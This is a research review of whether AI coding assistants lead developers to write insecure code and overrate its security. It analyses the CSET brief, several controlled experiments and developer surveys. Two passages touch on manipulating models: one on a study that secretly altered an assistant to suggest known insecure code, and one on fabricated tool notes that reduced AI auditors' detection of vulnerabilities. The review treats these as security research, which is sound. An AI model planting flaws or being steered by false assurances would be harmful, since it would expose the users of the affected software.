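# Developer Overreliance on AI Coding Assistants and False Confidence in Code Security

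## What automation bias means in coding, and what CSET asked

An AI coding assistant is software that uses a language model to write or change code. Stack Overflow, the question-and-answer site for programmers, surveys developers every year. Its *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reports that 44% of respondents used AI tools in 2023 and 79% in 2025.

Some of the code that assistants write contains a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker could exploit even if the code otherwise works. A developer who reviews the code may catch the flaw, or may ship the code believing it is secure. *Cybersecurity Risks of AI-Generated Code* (Ji, Jun and colleagues, 2024), a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, attributed this false confidence to automation bias and listed the extent of that bias as an open research question.

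### What the developer has to judge

How a developer checks suggested code depends on the kind of assistant. A completion assistant proposes the rest of a line, or the next few lines, while the developer types. GitHub Copilot worked mainly this way when GitHub previewed it in 2021. Many times an hour, the developer judges whether a suggestion matches what they were about to write. Familiarity with the surrounding code helps, but a few lines can be dangerous because of code far away in the program, for example if they wrongly assume that another function has already cleaned the user's input.

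In a chat, the developer describes a task in ordinary language, or pastes in code and asks what is wrong with it. The reply may be a whole function, along with an explanation that may be wrong. The code may also use outside packages. Ji and colleagues cite a 2023 test by the security company Vulcan Cyber in which ChatGPT answered 227 Python questions and recommended at least one nonexistent package in more than 80 of the answers. An attacker can publish malicious code under the name of a nonexistent package and wait for someone to install it, so the developer has to check the package as well as the code.

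A coding agent plans, edits files and runs commands over many steps, and the developer approves or reviews some of those steps. The developer decides whether to allow a command, then whether to accept a set of changes that may span many files. If the agent also wrote the tests, the developer has to judge whether they test the right things. The hardest task is noticing what the agent should have added but didn't.

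Developers have moved toward agents quickly. Stack Overflow found 31% of respondents using them in its 2025 survey and 59% in a smaller poll in April 2026. By October, 66% of AI users were using coding agents and 63% were using chatbots, according to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026). The research predates this shift. *Human-AI Experience in Integrated Development Environments* (Sergeyuk, Zakharov and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 89 studies from 2022 to 2024 and found that completion and chat dominated, and that about 53% of the studies focused on Copilot. The studies repeatedly report automation bias and overreliance, particularly among novices, but they mostly describe people checking lines and functions.

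### Why working code can be insecure

An ordinary test runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the outputs with the expected ones, but an attacker chooses different inputs. For example, in one prompt from its own experiment, CSET asked for a C function that copies a given number of bytes into a buffer, and said that the buffer is 256 bytes long, so there is plenty of room.

The obvious function works for every message of up to 256 bytes. If someone sends 300 bytes, the last 44 overwrite memory that belongs to something else, which can crash the program or, in the worst case, let an attacker run their own code. A single length check prevents this, but tests that use only normal messages will pass with or without it.

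A developer who runs code and sees it work has good evidence that it functions but very little that it is secure. Ji and colleagues see the same gap in how AI companies evaluate their models. HumanEval, a popular benchmark at the time, tests whether a model's solutions to 164 Python problems work. A model can score higher on HumanEval without writing safer code. The brief also cites a 2023 study by Meta in which models with more advanced coding abilities were more likely to produce insecure code.

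### Following wrong advice, and missing what the aid did not flag

The idea of automation bias predates language models and comes from human-factors research, which studies how people work with machines. A standard reference, the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), brought together two mostly separate lines of research. Research on complacency covered operators who stop monitoring an automated system closely, while research on automation bias covered people who let a decision aid replace their own checking.

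Automation bias leads to two kinds of error, which *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) restates for code security. In an error of commission, a person follows incorrect advice. For example, a developer asks for a function to store passwords, and the assistant proposes MD5, a fast and long-outdated way of scrambling them. The developer pastes it in. The flaw is visible in the code, and the developer could have found it by looking up MD5.

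In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the aid did not flag it. Suppose the developer wrote file-upload code and asks the assistant to review it. The assistant points out an unused variable and a missing error message. It does not mention that a user can choose a file name that makes the program overwrite files outside the upload folder. The developer fixes the two small problems and considers the code reviewed. The assistant gave no bad advice, so a study that measures only how often people accept bad suggestions would not count this error.

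Parasuraman and Manzey found that complacency occurs when people handle several tasks at once and their manual work competes with the automated task for attention. That seems to describe a developer who answers email while an agent edits the code better than one who looks at each completed line. This is an inference from other kinds of automation, not a finding about programmers.

A second model used to check code can also trust false information. Liu and Gao asked language models to audit C and C++ functions and gave them notes from an analysis tool, some of them fabricated. False assurances that a missing safety check was present lowered the models' detection of real vulnerabilities by up to 19 percentage points, while false alarms never significantly lowered their accuracy. The study tested models, so it does not directly show how people behave, but a developer who relies on an AI reviewer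 may be misled by the same false assurances.

Overreliance means checking an assistant's code less than the assistant's actual error rate warrants. Light checking would be sensible if the assistant were almost never wrong on some low-stakes task, so nobody can identify overreliance from a developer's behavior alone.

### Two meanings of overconfidence

People who say that AI assistants make developers overconfident may mean that developers with an assistant are more confident than developers without one, or that developers are more confident than the security of their code justifies. Either claim can be true without the other. In the invented numbers below, each pair gives the share of developers who believe their code is secure, then the share whose code is secure.

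| Invented case | Assisted group: believe / are secure | Control group: believe / are secure | More confident with the assistant? | More confident than the code deserves? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% / 80% | 60% / 60% | Yes | No, on average |
| B | 70% / 40% | 70% / 40% | No | Yes, in both groups |
| C | 80% / 40% | 60% / 60% | Yes | Yes, in the assisted group |

In case A, the assistant raises confidence, and the code improves just as much. In case B, both groups badly overrate their code, and removing the assistant would change nothing. Only case C fits the usual worry that the tool itself creates false confidence, the belief that one's code is secure when it is not.

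Even these averages can mislead, because they don't show how many developers wrongly believe their code is secure. In case A, 20 of every 100 assisted developers wrote insecure code, and all 20 could be among the 80 who feel confident. In case B, at least 30 of every 100 must have written insecure code that they believe is secure, and as many as 60 could have. To find the actual number, a researcher has to match each developer's belief with that developer's code.

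The two claims also need different evidence. To show that the assistant raises confidence, a study needs a control group that works without it. It can show that confidence is too high without a control group, as long as it has a reliable judgment of the code.

Experimenters usually judge the code by having experts grade each solution for known types of vulnerability, sometimes with help from automated checkers. They measure confidence by asking participants how secure they think their solution is, ideally after each task and before any feedback. They measure reliance by recording how many suggestions participants accept, how much code they copy from a chat, and how much of it they leave unedited.

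That last measure is the easiest to misread, because a developer who copies a secure answer unchanged has done nothing wrong. Ji and colleagues mention a Meta study of an internal assistant that used the acceptance rate to measure productivity, so a high rate can be a good sign in one study and a warning in another. For security, the informative figure is how often developers keep insecure suggestions.

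### What the CSET brief claims and what it leaves open

In the brief, Ji and colleagues report only "early indications" that users consider AI-generated code more secure than human-written code, and they warn that such users may accept insecure code without careful review. They cite the 2023 experiment by Perry and colleagues, in which students with an assistant wrote less secure code but were more likely to believe it was secure. They also acknowledge that other studies found no significant drop in security, and suggest that the pattern may vary with users' programming experience, their practice at prompting, and the time limit on the task.

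The brief's evidence for automation bias is weaker than it first appears. Ji and colleagues say that several studies observed it in human subjects, but they cite only two, the experiment by Perry and colleagues and a 2021 paper by Pearce and colleagues. The brief elsewhere describes the Pearce paper as finding vulnerabilities in about 40% of 1,689 programs that Copilot generated, which is a result about the tool's output and cannot show how people respond to it.

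CSET's own experiment did not measure human behavior either, so it does not show how often developers would catch bugs in AI-written code. Ji and colleagues put automation bias outside its scope. They gave five models, including GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, 67 prompts for C code and ran the answers through a program that searches for violations of safety rules. About 48% of the snippets compiled but contained a detectable bug, and about 30% passed. The prompts came from a set designed to provoke such bugs, and Ji and colleagues call the results a rough upper bound. The models date from early 2024 or before, so the 48% is a poor guide to the assistants of late 2026.

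The brief is firmer about responsibility. The work of verifying AI-generated code falls mainly on users, and Ji and colleagues argue that AI developers, organizations that produce code at scale, and policymakers should share the responsibility. Checking takes time, and some users will be less willing to do it than others. A large company may have a review process that catches a bad suggestion, while a small firm or a lone programmer may not.

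Two of the research questions at the end of the brief concern developers' behavior. The first is how much programmers show automation bias when they use these tools. The second is how much the bias worsens as models perform better and users become more proficient.

In wording the second question, CSET assumed a direction that the evidence does not clearly support. Sergeyuk and colleagues found overreliance especially among novices, which would suggest that proficiency helps. Better models could make developers less watchful, but they also leave fewer flaws to catch. For example, if an assistant writes insecure code 40% of the time and the developer catches half of it, 20% of the code ships with a flaw. If a better assistant errs 4% of the time and the developer relaxes and catches only a quarter of the insecure code, 3% ships with a flaw. The developer's checking is much worse in the second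 case but the software is much safer, so an answer to CSET's question would have to report both.

### What developers say about their trust

Ji and colleagues support their claim that users consider AI code safer partly with a survey from November 2023. Snyk's *AI Code, Security, and Trust* polled 537 people in technology roles, and 75.8% said AI code is more secure than human code. Snyk sells tools for finding vulnerabilities, including in AI-generated code, so it had a commercial interest in the subject. Only 37.6% of respondents gave "developer" as one of their roles, fewer than the 42.1% who chose developer management.

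In the same survey, 56.4% of respondents said that they sometimes or frequently ran into issues because of AI-suggested code, and 87% were at least somewhat concerned about the security implications. Snyk calls it cognitive dissonance to have these concerns and still rate AI code above human code, but someone can consistently think that AI code is often flawed and that human code is flawed more often. Guy Podjarny, who co-hosted *The AI Security Report*, an episode of the podcast The Secure Developer about the survey, also raised the possibility that respondents rate AI code above human code in general but below their own. The 76% figure reflects attitudes in 2023 and does not measure false confidence, because nobody examined any code.

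Newer figures look more guarded. Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) asked how far people trust the output of AI tools or agents in their work, and 14,304 answered:

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Trust it when they can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| Trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
| Trust it for low-risk tasks only | 16.3% |
| Do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
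| Trust it for many tasks, including important decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or do not use AI tools | 0.5% |

Stack Overflow counts every answer that expresses any trust, which gives 87%, and contrasts this with 31% the year before. The jump is mostly not interpretable because the 2025 survey asked people to rate their trust on a scale with a neutral option, while the 2026 survey let them trust AI under conditions. The two answers that grant trust for "many tasks" total 23% in 2026. The sample is also limited because respondents choose to take part and Stack Overflow recruits them mainly through its own channels, as Our World in Data notes in *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026).

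The most common answer, given by almost half of the respondents, was that they trust the output when they can easily verify it. This answer is also the hardest to interpret for security, because the survey did not ask what they count as verification. If they mean running the code and seeing the tests pass, they would trust the 256-byte copy function.

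## The case that AI assistants lower security and raise confidence

*Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2023) compared people who had an AI assistant with people who didn't. Unlike surveys about trust, it graded the code they wrote as well as asking them how secure they thought it was. Much of the worry about false confidence goes back to this experiment, and the CSET brief relied on it.

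### How the experiment worked

Perry and colleagues recruited students at two large US universities and a few professionals from four companies. Of the 47 participants they kept, 85% were students and 15% professionals. They randomly assigned about two people to use the assistant for every one who worked without it, which gave an assisted group of 33 and a control group of 14. Both groups could use the web, so the control group worked much as programmers did before AI assistants, with a search engine and documentation.

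The assistant ran on codex-davinci-002, an OpenAI model that continued whatever text or code it received. Participants typed a prompt into a separate panel and copied what they wanted from the reply. The model has long been superseded, and OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists shutdown dates of March 2023 and January 2024 for it.

Participants had up to two hours and knew the problems were security-related. Three graded tasks were in Python: encrypting and decrypting a string, signing a message with a given key, and opening files only if they are inside one directory. The fourth was a JavaScript function that adds a student to a database using SQL, the standard language for database commands. The fifth was a C function that turns a number like 7000000 into "7,000,000". Perry and colleagues dropped a sixth task because its wording was too vague. Two raters graded every answer for correctness and,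 separately, for security.

### Fewer secure answers on four of the five tasks

The table below shows how Perry and colleagues graded the answers. The last two columns count only the secure answers that also worked.

| Task | Assisted: secure | Control: secure | Assisted: secure and working | Control: secure and working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption | 21% | 43% | 21% | 43% |
| Signing | 3% | 21% | 3% | 21% |
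| File access | 12% | 29% | 6% | 21% |
| SQL | 36% | 50% | 24% | 43% |
| Number formatting in C | 21% | 14% | 0% | 7% |

These percentages represent very few people. On the signing task, 1 of 33 participants with an AI assistant gave a secure answer, compared with 3 of 14 in the control group. On file access, four people in each group did. One more secure answer in the control group would raise its percentage by seven points.

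The evidence is clearest for encryption, where 17 of the 33 assisted participants gave answers classed as insecure, compared with 2 of the 14 in the control group. Some of the 17 used ciphers that only swap one letter for another, which are easy to break.

The gap on the signing task seems to exist more because the assistant left people without a gradable answer than because it added flaws. The usual flaw, a poor source of randomness that came with the library people chose, was about equally common in both groups (61% assisted, 64% control). The groups differed more in how many answers were blank, did not run or used a library that the raters could not assess (36% assisted, 14% control).

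The flaw on the SQL task was SQL injection, which lets an attacker type text that the database will execute. A program is vulnerable if it pastes a user's text straight into a database command, and the assistant often built commands this way. Perry and colleagues write that 36% of the assisted group and 7% of the control group had this flaw, but their results table shows 21% for the control group, which is three people instead of one. The 21% figure is probably right, because the table matches the share of correct answers they report.

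Results in C were mixed. The assistant often answered in JavaScript or Go, and nobody copied its output directly. Assisted participants were more likely to let a number overflow the space set aside for it, but slightly more of their answers were secure overall. None of their seven secure answers did the task as set. Some left out the required commas or printed the number instead of returning it, which made the task easier and left fewer chances to make a mistake.

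Egli and Balebako (2026), in *How to Compare the Security of Code Written by Humans*, call it a common pitfall to grade the security of code that does not work. For example, a function that never reaches the database cannot expose it to injection. Excluding broken answers strengthens the case against the assistant, because the assisted group then does worse on all five tasks. But that result partly reflects who managed to finish, which is a separate issue from security.

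### A check that passes ordinary tests

In the file-access task, participants had to write a function that opens the file at a given path but refuses anything outside the directory "/safedir". One participant, a graduate student with 12 years of programming experience, first asked the assistant for a function that opens a file and then added the restriction to the prompt. The assistant returned a function that opens a file only if its path starts with "/safedir", and the student accepted it.

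Suppose the student had tested the function. It would have correctly opened "/safedir/notes.txt", because that path starts with the right characters. It would also have correctly refused to open "/etc/passwd", a system file that lists user accounts, because its path doesn't start with those characters.

An attacker would try "/safedir/../etc/passwd". This path also starts with "/safedir", so the check lets it through. But ".." means "go up one directory", so the operating system leaves "/safedir" and opens "/etc/passwd", the list of user accounts.

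The mistake is common enough that MITRE's *CWE-22*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, includes almost the same code as an example. The remedy is to work out where the path really leads before checking it. This also blocks symbolic links, which are entries inside the directory that point somewhere else. In the experiment, 24 of the 33 assisted participants and 7 of the 14 in the control group blocked neither trick. The participants who got it right either knew the remedy already or found it on the web. Perry and colleagues suggest that people with an assistant may have been less likely to search.

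### Higher confidence, and more trust where the code was insecure

Participants also rated how strongly they agreed that they had solved each task securely. The assisted group's average rating was higher on every task, including the four on which fewer of its answers were secure. This matches case C in the earlier table of invented numbers, where the assistant raises confidence and lowers security.

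The ratings of people whose answers were insecure are more informative than these averages. On encryption, they rated the security of their answers at 3.5 on average in the assisted group and 2.0 in the control group. The control average comes from only two people, so the gap is weak evidence that the tool caused false confidence. Perry and colleagues report no significance test for any of the confidence comparisons.

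They also asked people in the assisted group how much they had trusted the assistant to produce secure code. On the file access task, average trust was 4.0 among people with insecure answers and 1.5 among people with secure answers. Trust was higher among people with insecure answers on every other task too, though the average for secure answers on the signing task is one person's rating.

Other habits were also associated with security. Participants without security experience copied 22.4% of the assistant's encryption outputs, compared with 9.2% for those with experience. For SQL the figures were 25.3% and 6.7%, while for signing and file access they hardly differed. Of the secure answers, 87% differed substantially from the assistant's closest output. Only 1% of prompts mentioned security. Professionals may be no better about this. *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security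 API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) found that only two of 44 deliberately raised security in their prompts, although all of them knew it would count.

Perry and colleagues randomized who got the assistant but let participants decide how to use it, so the experiment can't establish that trust and copying made the code insecure. Someone who already knows that a path can contain ".." has a reason to distrust the prefix check and edit it, and that knowledge would explain the distrust, the editing, and the secure code that results. The work could also have affected trust, since participants rated their trust afterward, and anyone who had caught the assistant in a mistake would presumably rate it lower. If the assistant rarely produced a secure answer, secure answers also had to differ from its output, which would link editing to security. Telling developers to trust less and edit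 more might do little for those who don't know what to look for.

The screen recordings are better evidence of the tool's role, because Perry and colleagues used them to trace each mistake to its source. On the file access task, 73% of the assisted group mishandled symbolic links through a mistake that involved the assistant, and 15% through one that did not. For SQL injection, the figures were 30% and 6%. The recordings show where a flaw entered the code, but not whether the same person would have made the same mistake alone.

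### How strong the statistics are

Perry and colleagues report several statistically significant differences on individual tasks. By the usual convention, this means a p-value below 0.05, so a gap at least this large would occur less than 5% of the time if the assistant made no difference. The p-values were 0.017 for insecure encryption, 0.039 for secure signing, 0.019 for unhandled symbolic links and 0.041 for SQL injection.

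Only the signing result is a test of the share of secure answers. The same kind of test on the secure shares in encryption, file access and SQL gives p-values between 0.13 and 0.38. The SQL injection result also depends on the 7% figure. With the 21% from the results table, its p-value rises to about 0.3. The signing result involves four secure answers in total, too few for the test that Perry and colleagues used. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a p-value of 0.07. The encryption result holds up better, with a p-value of about 0.02 on the exact test.

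When a study makes many comparisons, some are likely to look significant by chance. Perry and colleagues corrected for this in a regression that controlled for student status, years of programming and whether someone had taken a security class. The assistant had no significant effect on any single task after the correction. Encryption again came closest, with a p-value of 0.018 against a corrected threshold of 0.01. Across all five tasks combined, the odds of a secure answer were about half as high with the assistant as without it, with a p-value of 0.056.

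Perry and colleagues wrote in the abstract of an earlier workshop version that participants with an AI assistant produced "less secure code". They changed this to "significantly less secure code" in the full paper, but the pooled result fits the earlier wording better.

A p-value of 0.056 does not show that the assistant was harmless, because with 14 people in the control group, the experiment could reliably detect only a large effect. On four of five tasks, the estimates suggest lower security with the assistant. It probably did lower the security of what these participants wrote, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

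The makeup of the two groups also limits the result. According to the participant list in the paper's appendix, the median participant had programmed for four years in the assisted group and six in the control group. The regression can adjust for experience only roughly in a sample this small. Six of the seven professionals were in the assisted group, so the experiment cannot meaningfully compare professionals who had the assistant with those who did not.

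Perry and colleagues acknowledge that students are probably not the main users of AI assistants, and that working developers may know more about security and have stronger reasons to test their code. Participants also had a time limit and worked on tasks that did not affect their jobs. The assistant's position on the screen and its response time in the custom interface may also have changed how people used it.

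### Professionals with an assistant that was wrong on purpose

In Perry and colleagues' experiment, the assistant's advice varied from prompt to prompt, so it is hard to say how often people would have caught a bad suggestion. *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (Oh et al., 2023) controlled the advice by altering a model to suggest known insecure code for the study's tasks, without telling the participants.

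The 30 participants were professional developers from three companies, with ten years of programming experience on average. Ten used the altered model as a code generator, which returned a whole snippet in response to a request in English. Ten used it as a completion tool, and ten had no assistant. All of them wrote Python code to encrypt social security numbers, query a database and look up an internet address. Oh and colleagues then checked for four flaws:

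| Flaw in the finished code | Code generator | Completion tool | No assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption key that an attacker could find or guess | 100% | 80% | 44% |
| Weak encryption mode | 80% | 30% | 11% |
| SQL injection | 90% | 80% | 90% |
| User's text can run as a system command | 70% | 50% | 20% |

People using the code generator ended up with the planted flaw in 33 of 40 possible cases, compared with 13 of 40 for those using the completion tool. Generator users typically wrote a short request, skimmed the reply and checked that the code ran. Most completion users started with a web search, and when they pasted in a complete example, the tool had nothing left to complete.

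Security expertise helped little. Twelve of the participants worked in cybersecurity, and none of the eight who had an assistant produced a secure key. Most of the specialists knew about the general issues but were unfamiliar with secure cryptographic practice, and said they had focused on getting the program to work in the time available.

In the SQL row, all nine vulnerable answers in the generator group contained the tool's own insecure code, so these developers clearly passed on its flaw. Yet nine of the ten developers without an assistant also wrote an injection flaw. A developer can therefore copy a vulnerability from an assistant and end up with a program no worse than the one they would have written alone.

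On the other tasks, the group without an assistant did much better, though often not because of what they knew. Four of them found the same web page, whose example happened to handle encryption securely. Eight avoided the command flaw by leaving a setting at its safe default. The harm from an assistant therefore depends partly on what developers would otherwise use, and here the assistant gave deliberately bad advice in place of a good search result.

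Oh and colleagues did not test an unaltered assistant, so their figures cannot show how much an ordinary one lowers security. The figures do show that experienced developers seldom caught insecure code from a generator, at least on short tasks unrelated to their jobs.

The study offers less evidence on confidence. Oh and colleagues asked participants how well they understood their code, not how secure they thought it was. On the encryption task, both groups with an assistant were more confident than the group without one, but on the other two tasks the group without one was the most confident.

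## The case that developers write insecure code and overrate it with or without AI

Developers may write insecure code and overrate its security whether or not they use an AI assistant. In Oh and colleagues' experiment, developers without an assistant did just as badly on the SQL task as those with one. Two early studies and two from 2026 support this view more broadly, some more strongly than others.

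### Two early studies with little sign of harm

In *Lost at C* (2022), Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues asked 58 students to write a shopping-list program in C. Half had a code-completion assistant running on an OpenAI Codex model. The students had two weeks to write 11 functions, and three of the researchers then searched the code for flaws without knowing who had used the assistant.

A nonsignificant difference doesn't show that an assistant is harmless, so Sandoval and colleagues used a non-inferiority test, which medical researchers use for side effects. They tested the assumption that the assistant raises the rate of severe flaws per line by more than 10%. They rejected it for functions that compiled (p = 0.04), but the result for functions that also passed the tests narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.06).

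The result depends somewhat on counting flaws per line, because the assisted group wrote more lines. The assisted group had 2.21 severe flaws per function that compiled, about 6% more than the control group's 2.09, but the difference is small by either measure.

Sandoval and colleagues also traced the source of the assisted group's flaws. The students had written 60% of the code themselves, and that part contained 63% of the flaws, so the suggestions were about as buggy as the students' own work. One mistake did spread through the assistant. Many students stored the address of an item's name instead of copying the name, so the program could later read memory it had already released. This mistake was more common in the assisted group, where it first appeared in a suggestion for 17 of the 24 students who made it.

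In *Does AI Make You Write Insecure Code?*, Sandoval (2026) looks back on the experiment and warns that nearly everyone writes flawed code in C, which can hide a difference between groups. Sandoval also warns that the result could be the opposite for web programs.

In *A User-centered Security Evaluation of Copilot*, Asare, Asokan and Nagappan (2023) gave 25 people, nearly all students, two problems to solve in C. Each person solved one with Copilot and the other without. The researchers scored each solution from 0 to 100 by the share of possible flaws it avoided. On the easier problem, a sign-in function, the median score was 81.8 with or without Copilot. On the harder one, which processed a file of transactions, it was 54.2 with Copilot and 41.7 without.

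Later papers cite this as a security benefit on complex tasks, but the evidence for it is very weak. The p-value on the harder problem was 0.36. Among the 17 people who had working solutions to both problems, the average score was slightly lower with Copilot (65.2) than without it (66.3).

### Freelancers with and without Gemini

Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, ran a much larger experiment. They recruited 159 developers through the freelancing website Upwork and split them equally between no AI, the free version of Google's Gemini and the paid version. Everyone wrote part of a Python web application that lets users register, log in and manage a list of links. Jost and colleagues asked everyone to pay attention to security but didn't reveal that the study was about AI, because a pilot participant had quit on learning that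 they would have to work without it.

Of the 159 solutions, 138 worked. Each of these earned one point for every one of five flaws it avoided:

| | No AI | Free Gemini | Paid Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score out of 5 | 1.81 | 2.07 | 2.26 |
| Insecure password storage | 40% | 17% | 20% |
| SQL injection | 21% | 7% | 14% |
| Cross-site scripting (a user's text can run as code in someone else's browser) | 79% | 85% | 66% |
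| Cross-site request forgery (another website can send requests in a logged-in user's name) | 96% | 93% | 96% |
| Poor checking of input | 83% | 90% | 78% |

Average results were better with Gemini, but the overall difference was not significant (p = 0.077). Most of the gain came from password storage and SQL injection, which participants seem to have known more about. Nineteen said they had taken steps against SQL injection, while only four mentioned request forgery. Gemini didn't always give secure code unprompted. One participant reported that the code in its first replies stored passwords as plain text.

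This is stronger evidence against a large harm than the lack of statistical significance suggests. With the free version, the odds of avoiding a flaw were 1.31 times those without AI (95% confidence interval 0.88 to 1.93). With the paid version, they were 1.54 times those without AI (1.06 to 2.25). Perry and colleagues estimated that the odds halved across their tasks, which is well outside both intervals. The comparison is rough because the two experiments graded different things, but an effect of that size would probably have shown up.

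Jost and colleagues conclude that Gemini can't fully substitute for programming experience, which had a significant effect. About five more years of experience raised the odds of avoiding a flaw by 23% according to their results table, although one passage in the text gives 43%. But the estimated benefit of paid Gemini was larger than that of five years' experience. That estimate was less certain and lost significance once they corrected for comparing several groups, so their data don't show which helps more.

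Security experience, which could mean anything from a course to a job in the field, made no difference among participants without AI. Those with experience scored 1.81 on average, and those with none scored 1.80. In the paid group, people with no security experience scored 2.68 and those with some scored 2.00, but these subgroups had only 19 and 31 members, so the gap may be due to chance.

Participants also rated the security of their own solutions, apparently on a seven-point scale. The averages were 5.23 without AI, 5.41 with free Gemini and 5.48 with paid Gemini. Jost and colleagues report no significance test for these ratings, but the differences between groups are small compared with how far all three groups overrated their code. At least 93% of the solutions in each group were open to request forgery. Participants could rate their code 5 out of 7 and still believe it had flaws, however,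 so these figures can't show how many were wrong.

The two groups with Gemini gave lower ratings, 4.20 and 4.06, for their trust in it to generate secure code. The questions differ, but participants seem to have thought more highly of their finished work than of the tool that helped write it. Forty-one of them said they trusted Gemini's suggestions because they could check them against their own knowledge or other sources.

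### Professionals whose code was never fully secure

Mousavi and colleagues asked more directly about belief. In their study, 44 professional developers each completed one Java task with Copilot, running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and another without AI. One task was to set up an encrypted connection to a server using the standard SSL/TLS protocols. The other was to count the unread messages in a Gmail inbox using OAuth, which lets people give a program access to an account without handing over their password.

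| | OAuth, with Copilot | OAuth, without | SSL/TLS, with Copilot | SSL/TLS, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote working code | 91% | 45% | 100% | 100% |
| Average time in minutes | 23 | 62 | 14 | 26 |
| Fully secure solutions | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Agreed they had solved the task securely | 77% | 64% | 64% | 77% |

On the SSL/TLS task, nobody checked that the name on the server's certificate matched the server they wanted to reach. Without that check, the program still connects normally, but an attacker with a valid certificate for another website can intercept the connection and read the traffic. On the OAuth task, every solution Mousavi and colleagues graded left out several recommended protections, including one that stops an attacker from using an intercepted login code.

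No developer wrote a fully secure solution without Copilot, so the share of secure solutions couldn't have fallen with it, even if its advice was terrible. Harm could only have appeared in the individual flaws, and everyone without Copilot already had most of these, which left little room for an increase. One exception was using an outdated or unspecified version of the protocol. Nineteen of the 22 people without Copilot made this mistake, as did 18 of the 22 with it.

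Programs that don't run usually don't ship, so Copilot may still have increased the amount of insecure code that could reach users. It doubled the number of people with working OAuth programs from 10 to 20, and all of those programs were insecure.

### Whether the assistant creates the false confidence

Both sides can agree that many developers overrate the security of their code. They disagree about whether AI assistants make that code less secure, and whether the assistants cause the false confidence or leave it unchanged.

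Mousavi and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that developers have false confidence even without AI. Across both tasks, participants agreed that they had solved the task securely for 31 of the 44 solutions written with Copilot and 31 of the 44 written without it. This is close to case B in the earlier table of invented numbers. Some participants without Copilot never got their OAuth program to work, so nobody graded its security, but none of the graded solutions justified the belief that they were secure.

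Although the totals are equal, more people were confident with Copilot on OAuth, and more were confident without it on SSL/TLS. Each gap is only three people, so both may be due to chance. A plausible explanation for the OAuth result is that people feel better about the security of a program that runs, and Copilot got far more of the OAuth programs running. On SSL/TLS, everyone's code worked, and confidence was no higher with Copilot. If this explanation is right, an assistant can raise confidence in security by making code work, even if developers place no special trust in AI.

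The other studies don't clearly support either side. Asare and colleagues found that people without Copilot were less confident and scored lower on the harder problem. In the Gemini experiment too, ratings and scores both rose slightly with AI. Only Perry and colleagues found that confidence rose while security fell.

### Why the results conflict

Newer models can't explain the early disagreement, because Sandoval and colleagues found no comparable harm using a Codex model from the same family as the one in Perry and colleagues' experiment. Model generation is a more plausible explanation for the Gemini results. Some of Perry and colleagues' participants got toy ciphers from their assistant, while Gemini often helped people choose a proper method for storing passwords. The tasks differ, but in both the developer knows what protection is needed and has to pick a method.

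Newer models still write less secure code than humans on some tasks. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) compared code by Anthropic's Claude with human code on 600 tasks and found vulnerabilities in 30.2% of Claude's solutions and 22.7% of the human ones. The difference was clearest in Python and not significant in Java. The benchmark's creators had picked tasks that earlier models failed, which may have put Claude at a disadvantage. No developer reviewed or edited Claude's code.

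How people received suggestions may matter more for the early studies. Participants in Perry and colleagues' experiment copied answers from a separate panel, while those in the two C studies mostly accepted short completions as they typed. Oh and colleagues found that developers let planted flaws into their code far more often when a tool returned whole snippets than when it completed code. Yet people also used Gemini to produce whole answers, and their code did not become less secure.

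The tasks differed in how much an assistant could worsen security. Perry and colleagues set short problems that some people could solve securely without an assistant. In the C program and the Java tasks, nearly everyone left out checks that the instructions never mentioned, so an assistant could hardly make the code less secure. Time pressure is a weaker explanation, because Mousavi and colleagues also gave people two hours and found no significant effect on security.

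The use of student participants cannot explain the conflicting results either. Sandoval and colleagues studied only students, Asare and colleagues studied almost only students, and neither found the drop in security. Freelancers may differ from developers in companies with security reviews, but no experiment here compares the two groups.

Nearly all of these participants knew that security counted, as did Perry and colleagues' participants. This limits how far any of the results apply to ordinary work, though it doesn't explain the disagreement. A developer whose manager asks only for a working login page may never think to ask the assistant about password storage, and would get whatever the assistant writes by default. The experiments could be missing this kind of harm, or a benefit if the default is better than what the developer would have written.

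Chance may explain more of the conflict than any of these differences. Suppose that 50% of developers write a secure answer without an assistant and 36% do with one, as in Perry and colleagues' SQL task. The number of people needed in each group to detect this drop 80% of the time, at the usual 5% threshold, is:

n = (1.96 × √(2 × 0.43 × 0.57) + 0.84 × √(0.50 × 0.50 + 0.36 × 0.64))² ÷ (0.50 − 0.36)² ≈ 195

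Here 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold, 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection, and 0.43 is the average of the two shares. The experiment would need about 390 people in total. The chance of detecting the drop is about 15% with 22 people per group, as on each of the Java tasks, and about the same with Perry and colleagues' groups of 33 and 14. Even Jost and colleagues chose their sample to detect a medium-sized effect, so they could easily have missed a small one.

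Studies this small will often differ in whether their results are statistically significant, even if the assistant has the same effect in all of them. Those that do find a significant harm will also tend to overestimate it, because only a large measured gap can reach significance in a small sample. Pooling the experiments would help, but the available meta-analysis, *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026), covers other outcomes.

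### Early evidence on coding agents

None of these experiments tested a coding agent. *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* (Vukovic, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 35 user surveys and noted that they also lacked analysis of work with agents.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides the largest body of data, with almost 18,000 agent sessions from real projects that open-source developers agreed to share. The researchers scanned the resulting code with Semgrep, which looks for known insecure patterns. When the agent wrote more than 99% of the code, the scanner flagged about 3.8 times as many new vulnerabilities per line as when people wrote all of it, and about 3.2 times as many as when people and agents wrote it together.

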